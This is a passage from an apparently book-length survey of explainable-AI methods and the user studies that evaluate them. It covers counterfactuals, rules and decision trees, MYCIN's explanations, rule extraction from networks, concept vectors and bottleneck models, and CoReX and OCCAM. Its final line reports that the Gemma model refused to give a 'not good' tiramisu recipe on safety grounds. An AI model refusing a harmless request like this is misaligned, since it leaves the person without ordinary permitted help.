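Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, compared these formats on a loan task. They asked 288 people, most with little lending experience, to accept or reject eight applications from a public dataset, with a small bonus for each right answer. Everyone first practised on eight other loans with feedback. One group worked alone. A second saw an AI's answer, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw all this plus one type of explanation: SHAP values, a rule, three similar applications or three counterfactuals.

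The AI's stated accuracy was 83%, but the researchers picked the loans so that it was right on only five of the eight. On the three it got wrong, between 72% and 85% of participants gave the same wrong answer. People also agreed with the AI more when its confidence was high, and found those decisions easier.

The explanation format made less difference. The planned test found no significant gain in accuracy for any format, and pairwise comparisons found no differences between groups. Cau and Spano still conclude that counterfactuals improved accuracy, based on follow-up analyses that separated the loans the AI got right from those it got wrong. The effect of counterfactuals on accuracy was +0.87 (in log-odds) when the AI was wrong, with an adjustment of −0.84 when it was right, which brings the effect close to zero. This suggests that any benefit came on the loans the AI got wrong, which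 would be valuable because it would mean less over-reliance. But each group had about 48 people, and each person saw only three loans the AI got wrong, so this possible benefit needs a dedicated test.

Similar examples had no measurable effect, although they looked almost the same on screen as the counterfactuals, with three rows of applicant details and the differences highlighted. If the counterfactual effect is real, the layout can't explain it. A more likely reason is that every counterfactual row showed a change that would reverse the AI's answer. Participants nonetheless rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP values.

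The "cognitive capabilities" in the title refer to need for cognition, a personality trait that is more a taste for thinking than an ability. The researchers measured it with six statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." People who scored above and below the median did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how hard they found the task.

### Liking an explanation and predicting with it

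The loan study measured people's decisions about loans, not how well they could predict the AI. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) had tested how well 127 people could predict a simulated app that classifies drinkers as over or under the legal limit to drive. The app used five features: units of alcohol, drinking time, weight, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach. To make a counterfactual, the researchers changed one feature in steps, such as one unit of alcohol or 15 kg of weight, until the app's classification changed.

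One group read counterfactuals, for instance that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read causal explanations, for instance that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only the verdict. All participants judged 40 cases with feedback and then 40 more without feedback or explanations.

| Group | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
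|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Verdict only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy slightly over the bare verdict, but not significantly over causal explanations. People were still clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more. Part of this gap may reflect dislike of the causal sentences, since neither satisfaction nor trust was significantly higher with counterfactuals than with the bare verdict. The counterfactuals also gave information that the causal explanations didn't, a second value for the feature.

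The type of feature had a larger effect. People predicted better when asked about gender or stomach fullness, which had two possible values each, than about weight or drinking time, which had 36 and 60. They improved with practice only on the two-valued features, whichever explanation they saw. For the refused applicant, "with a guarantor" is complete, but "with a debt of 25,000" leaves the limit unclear.

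Celar and Byrne (2023) followed this up in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, using more closely matched wording, such as "if she had drunk fewer units" and "because she drank many units". In the first experiment, 177 people rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the app's decisions no better with them. In the second, people said whether they themselves would drive, and those who had seen counterfactuals agreed with the app more often. But counterfactuals were ahead on only eight of the 16 cases, and causal explanations were ahead on six.

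Celar and Byrne also relabelled the same cases as a chemical-safety problem, so that units of alcohol became pH and stomach fullness became a "PNEC rating". Accuracy in the first experiment was 66% with the drinking labels and 56% with the chemical ones. The logic was identical, so the difference came from people's familiarity with the concepts. Prior knowledge probably accounted for much of the accuracy, but there was no group without explanations to show how much.

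### Ranges instead of single points

Röber and colleagues tested whether explanations improve when they give a range of values that would all change the output. For the loan, this might read, "With an income between 78,000 and 86,000 and a debt between 20,000 and 29,000, we would have approved you." The applicant can see that a range of debts would lead to approval, and that approval also depends on her income.

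In one study, 236 participants estimated house prices with help from an AI. Each group saw either no explanation, SHAP values, a single counterfactual or a range. The counterfactuals showed what would have lowered the AI's estimate by €50,000. When participants could see the AI's estimate, only the range group judged the true price significantly better than the group without explanations. No format helped participants later predict the AI's estimates for new houses.

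The range group also chose to let the AI decide more often when they could see all the details of a house. The paper found no significant differences between the three explanation formats, although it calls ranges superior. The experiment did not vary the AI's accuracy to see whether people relied on it at the right times, so more reliance isn't necessarily an improvement.

### Why this and not that

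The main psychological argument for counterfactuals is that people usually want to know why one thing happened and not another. The applicant asks why the lender refused her instead of approving her, and a counterfactual makes that contrast explicit, which many heat maps leave unclear. Celar and Byrne add that people who hear a counterfactual picture both the facts and the alternative, while a causal statement at first brings only the facts to mind. Picturing both gives people more to reason with but takes more effort.

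Counterfactuals also suggest what to do, provided the person can change something relevant. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations in smart homes, found that when nothing relevant could change, counterfactual and causal explanations differed only in wording. Even a change the person can make may have side effects that the model's calculation leaves out. If the applicant clears her debt by selling the van she works from, her income may fall below 60,000, and the lender would then refuse her again.

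A counterfactual is probably more useful than a set of attributions to someone who wants to contest or reverse a single decision. But it is a poor way to learn how the model treats other people, and the prediction experiments are consistent with this. The lender could add the guarantor route and the income condition to the letter, but that would more or less mean writing out its rule.

### The five questions

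| Question | Counterfactual explanations | Similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Concepts** | They use the model's input features, as attributions do. | They use the same features, but the reader sees whole cases and must decide which details matter. |
| **Links** | There is one link, from a particular change to a different output, with everything else held fixed. | There are none. |
| **Inference** | The applicant can safely predict the effect of that change on her own case. Predictions about her brother, or about other changes, may fail. | She has to guess a rule, and several rules with different predictions fit the same examples. |
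| **Faithfulness** | The result is exact for the altered input if the software ran the model on it. It doesn't show how the model behaves elsewhere. | The outputs can be the model's own, but the measure of similarity often isn't. Debts of 29,000 and 31,000 are close neighbours that this model treats differently. |
| **Effort** | One sentence is quick to read, but the user has to keep two situations in mind. Three full rows of altered details are harder. | Glancing at three cases is easy. Working out a rule from them is not, especially with many features. |

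## Rules and decision trees

The lender can show the applicant every route to approval by printing its rule: "Approval requires either an income of at least 60,000 and a debt below 30,000, or a guarantor." A rule links named conditions to an output with "if", "and" and "or". A decision tree presents the same content in a series of questions, where each answer determines the next. This lender's tree could start with the guarantor, then cover income and then debt. Its four paths cover all eight combinations of the three facts.

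| Path through the tree | Result | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| guarantor | approve | 4 |
| no guarantor, low income | refuse | 2 |
| no guarantor, high income, low debt | approve | 1 |
| no guarantor, high income, high debt | refuse | 1 |

The refused applicant is on the last path and her brother is on the second. The printed rule also shows her the exact cut-offs, which the similar applicants' files did not, so she can predict the result for anyone whose details she knows.

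A refused loan applicant needs to see the whole decision tree to tell which factors mattered. Some systems show only the path for the current case, and "no guarantor, high income, high debt: refused" is easy to misread. Her high income seems to count against her, but it appears only because the tree checks income before debt. Without a guarantor, high debt leads to refusal at any income. A tree that checked debt before income would make the same decisions and leave income off her path.

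A user who has the full rule seems to have everything she needs to reason with it, because she recognises its concepts, can see how they are linked, and can draw correct inferences about anyone. The medical expert systems of the 1970s are a good test of this because they consisted largely of rules.

### MYCIN's "why" and "how"

MYCIN was a Stanford University program for identifying the bacteria behind an infection and recommending antibiotics. It had several hundred if-then rules from medical experts, many with a number for the strength of the evidence. It worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules with conclusions about identity, and the conditions in those rules became new goals. When it needed a fact about the patient, it asked the doctor.

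*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained its advice. The program kept a tree of its goals and recorded which rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. If the doctor responded to a question by typing "why", the program went one step up the tree and displayed the rule that needed the answer. If the doctor typed "how", it went down the tree to whatever had established a fact.

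In one consultation, MYCIN prompted the doctor to enter whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed "why". The program listed what it had already established about the organism, which was rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory stain) and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then displayed the rest of the rule: if the infection came from outside the hospital, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. When the doctor typed "why" again, the program displayed the rule that used the family to identify the organism. When the doctor asked how it had established the oxygen finding, it cited another rule. For the stain result, it cited the doctor's own earlier answer.

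These explanations were faithful almost by construction, since the program displayed the same rules that it ran on.

### What the rules left out

William Clancey, who had joined the project in 1975, built a second program, GUIDON, to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The explanations helped students surprisingly little. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey traces the problem to knowledge that the rules omitted.

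One rule in MYCIN was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline is an antibiotic that accumulates in growing bones and can permanently discolour a child's teeth. Neither the rule nor the rest of MYCIN included this reason. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls knowing what all the words in the rule meant but not why it was correct.

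A doctor can follow the rule for ordinary patients without knowing the reason for it. But suppose a child has a potentially fatal infection that tetracycline would treat. A doctor who knows that the rule is meant to protect teeth can see that it should be broken in this case. The rule alone is enough to predict what MYCIN will advise for this child, but not to judge whether the advice is right.

MYCIN's rules also didn't specify how their "if" and "then" parts were related, and Clancey calls them "links without labels". Clancey sorts the justifications for the rules into four kinds: properties that identify an organism, causes, everyday facts (a male patient is not pregnant) and medical definitions. All four were written in the same "if"/"then" form. A rule could state that there is no white cell count without a complete blood count, but the rule language could not express that the white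 cell count is part of the complete blood count.

The rules also left out some useful concepts. One rule goes straight from a white cell count below 2.5 to three kinds of bacteria. Clancey fills in the steps with concepts doctors already have. A low count is a sign of a weakened immune system, and a weakened patient is prone to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body, including these three.

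Some conditions in MYCIN's rules weren't medical evidence. A rule linking alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis required the patient to be over 17, which kept the program from asking doctors about a child's drinking. MYCIN also tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. A student learning diagnosis from the program could easily mistake this order for a diagnostic strategy.

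Clancey's evidence comes from analyzing the rules and building a tutor, not from a trial with students. Clancey grants that doctors often can't justify rules they follow every day, and that a student who always reasoned from causes would be slow. A justification can also be useful without being true. For example, medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose, an explanation biologists later discredited.

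### Adding reasons and leaving out detail

Designers of later expert systems tried to supply the missing knowledge. Southwick's *Explaining reasoning* (1991) distinguishes three types of explanation, using the example of a car whose engine has died. A reasoning trace, which is what MYCIN gave, reports that the engine spluttered and that this can mean a faulty fuel filter. A strategic explanation adds that there were three engine subsystems to check and that the symptoms suggested checking the fuel system first. A deep explanation describes the mechanism, in which a clogged filter stops petrol from reaching the carburettor.

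NEOMYCIN, Clancey's reworking of MYCIN, stored its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical knowledge, so it could explain that it was asking about a recent hospital stay to fill in the patient's medical history. William Swartout designed XPLAIN to give deep explanations. Its developers supplied a causal model of the subject and some general principles, and XPLAIN used them to write the advice program itself. It recorded how it had done so, which let it cite the facts behind each step.

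The Explainable Expert Systems framework treated explanation as a dialogue. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) gives the example of a system that advised a programmer to replace one command with another. The two commands differed in many ways, but the system mentioned only the difference that affected the programmer's goal of making the code easier to maintain. It also defined a technical term that, according to its records, the programmer didn't know. It stored the plan behind each explanation so that it could answer follow-up questions.

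Just reorganising MYCIN's rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours with the people who had written them. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) argue in *Machine Reasoning Explainability* that using symbols does not by itself make modern logic-based systems explainable.

Long explanations are also a problem. Southwick notes that a reasoning trace can easily overwhelm its reader, and several early systems filtered out steps. *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (Saribatur, Langer and Schmid, 2026) tested two ways of simplifying a trace with 99 participants, who learned made-up rules about flowers, mushrooms and cacti. For each rule, they saw two examples with explanations and then classified six new cases without explanations.

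In a simplified version of the flower rule, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, lives in water or mud, and has a head larger than its leaves. One group saw full explanations. For a second group, the researchers removed details that were the same in every case, such as spiky leaves if all the flowers had them. For a third group, they combined details that led to the same result, so "water" became "water or mud". A fourth group saw explanations with both changes.

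Grouping made people more accurate, with or without removal, although the overall effect of the format was barely significant (p = 0.049). Removal alone did not significantly improve accuracy. People who got both changes answered faster than those who got full explanations or grouping alone. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that grouping aids understanding and removal saves effort. The second conclusion is less secure, because they report no significant gain in speed from removal alone, which only 15 people received.

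Participants classified 82% of positive cases correctly but 70% of negative ones. Older research also found negative cases harder when a rule joins its conditions with "and". The explained examples were all positive, which may have contributed to the gap.

Removing details can also lead to wrong inferences later, because a detail that is irrelevant in one set of cases may matter in others. If none of this year's loan applicants had a guarantor, the lender could drop guarantors from the printed rule and still describe every decision correctly. But the shortened rule would give the wrong answer for a low earner who applied with a guarantor next year.

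### Rules against weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested how well people can predict a model's output from rules, as they had done for attributions in the CoAX study. They trained small neural networks on six features each to classify wines by quality and mushrooms as poisonous or edible. Participants saw the classes only as "Type 1" and "Type 2", which kept them from relying on what they knew about wine or mushrooms.

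One group saw a decision tree two or three questions deep. Another saw a numerical weight for each feature. Multiplying each feature's value by its weight and adding the results gave a total whose sign was the answer. A hybrid group saw either the tree or the weights at random. Unlike SHAP values, the tree and the weights stayed the same from case to case.

The 340 participants each made 40 forward predictions with feedback. They then did 40 counterfactual trials without feedback, in which they changed one feature as little as possible to reverse the network's answer. Some trials showed the explanation and others hid it. (The paper gives a total of 27,600 trials, though 340 people doing 80 each makes 27,200.) Three direct comparisons between rules and weights showed clear differences:

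| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Forward, wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Counterfactual, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Neither format was better overall. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the tree did well on mushrooms because the features there have effects that are less linear, which weights capture poorly, and because the mushroom tree was slightly smaller. Counterfactual accuracy on mushrooms did not differ significantly between the formats.

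Hiding the tree lowered forward accuracy with rules from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. Forward accuracy with weights or the hybrid did not change significantly.

To explain such results, the researchers built CoXAM, a computer simulation of a participant. It has a memory, a decision process and a controller that chooses strategies. The memory holds small items, such as the weight for alcohol. Each item has an activation,

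A = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^(−0.5)) − m + ε

where tⱼ is the time since the item's jth use, m counts its mismatches with what the person is trying to recall, and ε is random noise. The simulated person recalls the item with the highest activation, provided it is above a threshold. Frequent and recent use therefore makes an item easier to recall.

The decision process turns evidence into an answer. With weights, the evidence is strong when the features mostly push the same way. With a tree, it is strong when the values are far from the cut-offs. Stronger evidence makes the answer faster and more reliable. The controller picks a strategy, such as doing the sum roughly or following the tree, by trading accuracy against time:

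value = probability of being right − γ × expected time

Here γ is the cost the person puts on time.

The memory model may explain why trees are hard to recall. A weight is a single item, and someone who forgets one of six weights can still add up the rest. Each question in a tree involves three items: the feature, the cut-off and where the answer leads. A path through three questions therefore has ten items, counting the result, and forgetting any one of them can prevent a person from reaching the result. If each item had an independent 95% chance of recall, a person would remember all ten only about 60% of the time.

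Comments from an earlier think-aloud study with 24 students fit this account. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the correct cut-off was 0.72. Another recalled a path that tested alcohol twice, at 11 and then at 9.8, which can be confusing. Students who saw weights often ignored the exact numbers and remembered only the direction in which the main features shifted the prediction.

CoXAM's forward accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91 across conditions, and its counterfactual accuracy at 0.72. However, the researchers had fitted it to these same participants, so the match doesn't show how well it would predict new ones. The study also had no group without explanations. People who did well with the weights hidden may have remembered them or learned from the feedback.

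### When the rule only approximates the model

Forgetting explains less of the poor counterfactual results, since the simulation's accuracy on that task depended only modestly on recall. A larger problem was that the tree only approximated the network. The researchers had chosen cases on which the two agreed 90% of the time. But when simulated users had the tree in view and moved a wine's value just past one of the tree's cut-offs, they reversed the tree's answer 61% of the time and the network's only 33%. For mushrooms, the figures were 69% and 49%. Many inferences that were valid for the tree were therefore wrong for the network.

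An explanation can match a model's decisions in most cases and still give bad advice, because the smallest change that reverses the explanation's prediction puts the user just past its cut-off. Suppose the lender uses a neural network that approves people like the applicant only if their debt is below 24,000, and prints the rule with the 30,000 cut-off as a summary. Few applicants have debts between those two figures, so the rule matches nearly all decisions. The applicant follows the rule and pays her debt down to 29,000, but the network refuses her again. In the simulation, users who went further past the cut-off succeeded more often.

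Researchers have extracted rules from neural networks for decades. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) describes an early method, Trepan, which queries a network and builds a decision tree that approximates its outputs. The usual measure of success is fidelity, which *NN2Rules* (2022) defines as the share of test cases on which the rules and the network agree. The paper emphasizes fidelity on the cases the network gets wrong, since people often use explanations to investigate errors.

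Fidelity in this sense is weaker than faithfulness because two models can give the same outputs through different decision processes, as *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) points out. A tree based on debt, for example, may closely match a network that uses a correlated feature such as postcode. One check is to compare which features most affect each model's outputs. But the two lenders with identical attributions for the applicant followed different rules, so agreement on this check is also weak evidence of faithfulness. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026) instead ties if-then rules about a language model's behaviour to individual neurons.

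There may be no short set of rules that describes a large model. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracted rules for internal features of GPT-2 small, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. Describing most features well took around 100 rules each. Many features also depended on exceptions, in which one word cancels the effect of others. These exceptions are hard to discover from examples of what activates a feature.

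### The five questions

1. **Concepts.** Rules can use the model's input features or broader concepts built from them. MYCIN had a concept for a patient with weakened defences, for example, but none for a low white cell count. Rules about images first need visual concepts.

2. **Links.** The "and", "or" and cut-offs are explicit. The "if" is not, because it may stand for a cause, a piece of evidence, a definition or a programmer's shortcut.

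3. **Inference.** A complete rule settles what the model will do in any case, while a single path settles only the cases that follow it. To judge when the rule itself should give way, the user needs the reason behind it.

4. **Faithfulness.** Rules are exact if the system runs on them. If they imitate another model, a high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee good advice about what to change.

5. **Effort.** A small tree is quick to follow while it is in view. In the CoXAM simulation this took about 9 seconds, compared with 11 for judging from weights. Remembering the tree is much harder, and many people struggle to read either format at first: Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed their comprehension questions.

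## Concepts and relations in image classifiers

A rule about loans can use concepts such as income and debt because the lender's file already has fields for them. An image classifier starts from pixels, so to explain a classification with "it's a teapot because it has a spout and a handle", someone must first find something in the network that corresponds to a spout.

Researchers look for concepts in a neural network's internal activity. The network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers, called activations. Activations in later layers tend to respond to larger patterns, such as stripes, wheels or eyes.

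### A direction for "spout"

A concept activation vector is a direction in this activity that researchers learn from examples of a concept. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, use a simple version. They collect pieces of images that show the concept and pieces that don't, run both sets through the network, and record the activations at one layer. The vector is the average for the first set minus the average for the second:

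v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose a layer has just two activations (real ones have hundreds or more). They average 0.8 and 0.3 for pictures of spouts, and 0.2 and 0.5 for other pictures. The vector for "spout" is then (0.6, −0.2).

To test whether spouts count towards "teapot", one takes the gradient of the teapot score, which gives the rate at which the score rises with each activation. If the gradient for an image is (2, 1), its dot product with the "spout" vector (0.6, −0.2) is 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1. This is positive, so a small step in the "spout" direction raises the teapot score. A method called TCAV reports the share of a class's images for which this dot product is positive.

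The vector depends heavily on the examples. If most of the example spouts were photographed in kitchens, the vector will point partly towards kitchens, and "spout" may score highly even if the network ignores spouts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the TCAV score captures only an association between the concept and the prediction. To show that the concept affects the output, researchers must change the concept and see whether the output changes.

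### Forcing the network through named concepts

The first part of a concept bottleneck model predicts a score for each named concept, and the second part predicts the class from those scores alone. An image might get 0.9 for "spout", 0.8 for "handle" and 0.1 for "flowers", and the second part might predict "teapot" from these scores. If the "spout" is really a painted bird's beak, the user can set that score to zero and see whether the predicted class changes.

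Training such a model usually takes many images with concept labels. The scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest, which researchers call leakage. For example, if the list has no entry for "lid", the network may learn to give slightly higher "handle" scores to objects with lids, and the second part may learn to use the difference. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that models with graded scores are more prone to leakage when the list of concepts is incomplete.

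Both methods usually give the user a list of concepts, each linked to the class but not to the other concepts. Such a list cannot adequately explain some classes.

### The same parts in a different order

*Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of altered photographs called Picasso. One class contains normal faces, and the other contains faces whose eyes, nose and mouth have swapped places. Both classes have the same parts, so no rule based only on a list of parts can separate them.

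Relations can. If the eyes count as one part, there are six ways to stack the three parts from top to bottom:

| Order, top to bottom | Eyes above nose | Nose above mouth | Normal face |
|---|---|---|---|
| eyes, nose, mouth | yes | yes | yes |
| eyes, mouth, nose | yes | no | no |
| nose, eyes, mouth | no | yes | no |
| nose, mouth, eyes | no | yes | no |
| mouth, eyes, nose | yes | no | no |
| mouth, nose, eyes | no | no | no |

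The rule "eyes above nose and nose above mouth" picks out the normal face. Someone who knows it can also predict how the classifier will label a new picture with the nose and mouth swapped. A heat map that highlights all three parts wouldn't let them predict this.

### How CoReX finds its rules

CoReX, a method from Finzel and colleagues, produces rules of this kind for an already trained network in four steps.

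1. **Find the concepts.** The last convolutional layer of the network has hundreds of filters, each of which responds to some pattern wherever it appears in the image. CoReX treats every filter as one concept. Starting from the output, it shares the score out backwards among the neurons according to how much each contributed:

   Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the higher layer, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i below it, and wᵢⱼ is the weight between them. Blocking all filters but one gives a heat map for that filter. CoReX keeps the filters whose relevance is above a threshold.

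2. **Locate them.** It draws an outline around each filter's bright region and works out relations between the outlines, such as "above", "right of", "overlaps" and "close to".

3. **Learn rules.** A program called Aleph starts with one image that the network put in the class and writes down everything known about it as a single, very specific rule. It then looks for a shorter version that covers more images from the class and, ideally, none from the other. It sets aside the images covered and repeats the process with the rest.

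4. **Translate.** A template turns the result into a sentence.

Aleph learns from the network's answers rather than the true labels, so the rules should reproduce the network's mistakes too. One rule for distinguishing teapots from vases classifies an object as a teapot if there is a spout to the right of a handle. Only teapots that face right meet this condition. A user who saw just this rule might infer that flipping the photograph would change the network's answer from teapot to vase, so the explanation needs another rule for teapots that face left.

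### Do the rules match the network?

CoReX's rules agreed with the network on 98.6% to 100% of images across four image sets: the faces, photographs of men and women, teapots and vases, and slides of colon tissue. This is less impressive than it sounds because Finzel and colleagues learned separate rules for the training and test images, and the figures seem to measure agreement on the same images that produced each set of rules. The rule learner, Aleph, also stores any image it can't cover with a rule as its own case, which makes near-perfect agreement easy to reach. With a different rule learner, Popper, agreement on the faces was only 85% to 89%.

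The masking test is more informative because it changes the network. Finzel and colleagues first switched off the filters below the relevance threshold, then also switched off those that appeared in the rules. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier finds every member of a class with no false alarms.

| Images | Low-relevance filters off | Rule filters off as well |
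|---|---|---|
| Faces, training | 0.992 | 0.299 |
| Faces, test | 0.992 | 0.669 |
| Women and men, test | 0.871 | 0.808 |
| Teapots and vases, training | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Colon tissue, test | 0.937 | 0.937 |

The network clearly needed the rule filters for faces, but it did equally well without them for teapots and tissue, so the rules for those two classes name concepts it didn't need. The result for faces also lacks a comparison, and switching off 44 other relevant filters might have reduced performance just as much.

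Masking also doesn't test the relations. Switching off a "spout" filter removes spouts whether they are left or right of the handle. Because of how the Picasso dataset was built, a network that separates its two classes almost perfectly must use the arrangement somehow. But a filter in a late layer covers a large part of the image and may respond to "nose between eyes and mouth". The network could then be detecting arrangements with single filters rather than comparing positions as the rule suggests.

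### Numbered concepts and bird experts

Aleph's rules identify concepts by number when they should use names. The rule that covered the most training faces was "Face, if concept 357 above of concept 407", and it applied to only 44 of 257. Together, the rules for the training faces used 44 filters, which is a lot for a user who would be satisfied with an explanation based on eyes, nose and mouth.

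On the tissue slides, one rule covered 213 of 250 cancerous training samples: "Cancerous, if concept 1097 is bottom right of concept 247". A pathologist can't reason with this rule until someone looks at the regions the concept numbers refer to and names them. The rule is also open to doubt, because tissue can lie on a slide at any angle, so "bottom right" shouldn't matter.

Finzel and colleagues asked four people experienced in identifying birds to rank explanations for a classifier that distinguishes similar species. In one task, the network separated Brewer's and vesper sparrows from song and fox sparrows. The experts compared a heat map, a sentence made from the rules, the two together, and an official description of the species. They ranked the combined explanation and the official description above the heat map or the sentence alone.

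The experts agreed fairly well about sparrows but hardly at all about blackbirds. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.70 for the 32 sparrow items, 0.18 for the 32 blackbird items and 0.44 overall. Nobody had to predict what the network would do, and Hase and Bansal's students had shown that such ratings reveal little about how well people can predict it. The official descriptions also describe birds, not the network, so the experts may have favoured explanations that were accurate about birds. If a network recognised sparrows by the twigs behind them, a faithful explanation would probably have ranked badly.

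CoReX may be more useful for finding faults. The network labelled one photograph of a man as female, but the photograph matched none of the rules for "female", which suggests that the network had used something unusual. In another case, a rule relied on an artefact at the border of the picture. To repair the explanation, Finzel and colleagues barred the filter responsible from the rules and ran Aleph again, leaving the network unchanged. The new rules covered everything the old ones had except the odd picture.

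### Links that a user can change

Some relations, such as "above" and "right of", describe where things are in the picture, while others describe what depends on what. In concept graph models, which *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) credits to Dominici and colleagues among others, some concepts feed into other concepts instead of directly into the output.

Suppose a network estimates from a photograph of a road whether a car will need longer to brake. Its graph runs from "rain" to "wet road" to "longer braking", and a user can trace the answer back along the arrows. If the network has misclassified a dirty lens as rain, she can correct "rain", which updates "wet road" and then the answer. In a plain bottleneck model, both concepts would feed the output directly, so she would have to notice and correct "wet road" as well.

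She can also set "wet road" to "no" and leave "rain" alone. The answer changes but the rain score doesn't, because effects travel only in the direction of the arrows. Or she can cut the arrow between the two and see how much the answer depended on it. These are experiments in Peirce's sense, and she gets the results from the network itself.

The arrows may still not match real-world causes. A network could learn from photographs that umbrellas lead to wet roads. Knowing about that arrow would help a user predict the network's output, but it would mislead a user who wanted to know how to keep the road dry. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) try to fix this by arranging the concepts according to a model of real-world causes. They argue that networks without this structure are harder to use for causal reasoning and harder to hold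 to fairness constraints. Their method depends on the accuracy of the causal model it uses. Leakage is also still possible, because a correct arrow between two badly measured concepts can carry almost any information.

### OCCAM's ontology

A concept graph model has to be built as one from the start. OCCAM (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) is designed for classifiers whose internal workings are hidden, and requires only submitting images and reading the scores.

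A multimodal language model first proposes concepts for an image, such as "beak" and "feathers". A segmentation program finds each one, and an inpainting program erases it and fills the gap with plausible background. If x is the original image and x̃ the edited one, the concept's contribution is the drop in the score for the class that the network originally chose:

s = f(x) − f(x̃)

OCCAM stores the results for a whole dataset in an ontology, here a database of classes, images, concepts, pieces of evidence and the labelled connections between them. A user can then ask, for example, which concepts matter most for "macaw". A query averages the drops over the relevant images, and a language model puts the result into words.

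In the paper's example, removing "parrot", "avian", "macaw" or "plumage" caused large drops on average, while removing "beak" or "eye" caused small ones. According to the generated explanation, the classifier relies more on high-level category cues than on beaks and eyes. But removing the "avian" part of a picture removes the bird, so the drop would be large for almost any classifier that uses the bird at all. The ontology records how much of the image each concept covers, so a careful user could compare concepts of similar size.

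OCCAM also removes concepts one at a time, which can hide an "or" relation, where either of two concepts is enough. An applicant with a guarantor, a high income and low debt would still be approved without the guarantor, and also if her debt were high. Testing each fact separately would suggest that neither matters. Similarly, if either a beak or a wing is enough for the classifier, removing just one will cause only a small drop. The ontology's connections record only which concept, image and result belong together, so the user has to work out any "and" or "or" relation from further experiments.

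### Whose concepts?

In all of these methods except CoReX, the concepts arrive with ordinary English names. Whether they should is a matter of dispute.

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that AI systems need a shared vocabulary of symbols that already mean something to their users. They take no position on whether the system should use symbols in its own reasoning. They argue that the alternatives are worse: having people learn the machine's internal representations, which they call a poor way to design our own future, or having people and machines exchange raw images and videos, which would overload people as soon as a task became complicated.

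Kambhampati and colleagues propose collecting concepts from users and training a classifier to detect each one. In one of their systems, a user asks why the AI didn't follow the plan she expected. The system tests many situations in a simulator and looks for an explanation in her terms, such as a missing precondition for one of the actions. If no combination of her concepts explains the decision, the system can flag that the vocabulary is incomplete and ask for more concepts. They accept that a superhuman AI might have to teach people new concepts, much as tutoring software does.

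In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that new concepts will be needed far more often. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where the two seem to agree. In 2017, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a review was positive. Calling it "sentiment" encourages researchers to assume that it works like human sentiment. A new name would remind them that they still have to find out whether it does.

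Hewitt and colleagues argue for coining new words even when a long description in ordinary words would work. They say that doing without the word "house" would be possible but exhausting, and that a short word can combine with others, as in "houseboat". A good new word is also general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

Their proof of concept used Gemma, a small language model from Google. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, leaving the rest of the model alone. They tried three words:

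- **Length.** Without the new word, Gemma never met the requested lengths of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words in the test. With it, many more answers did.
- **Diversity.** Asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding a random target in 100 guesses. The new word made its guesses much more varied.
- **Gemma's own "good".** This word came from answers that Gemma had itself rated highly or poorly. Requests for "extremely good" answers, using the new word, got an average of 3.8 out of 5 from Gemma, against 3.2 for "extremely not good". When asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, it refused on safety grounds.

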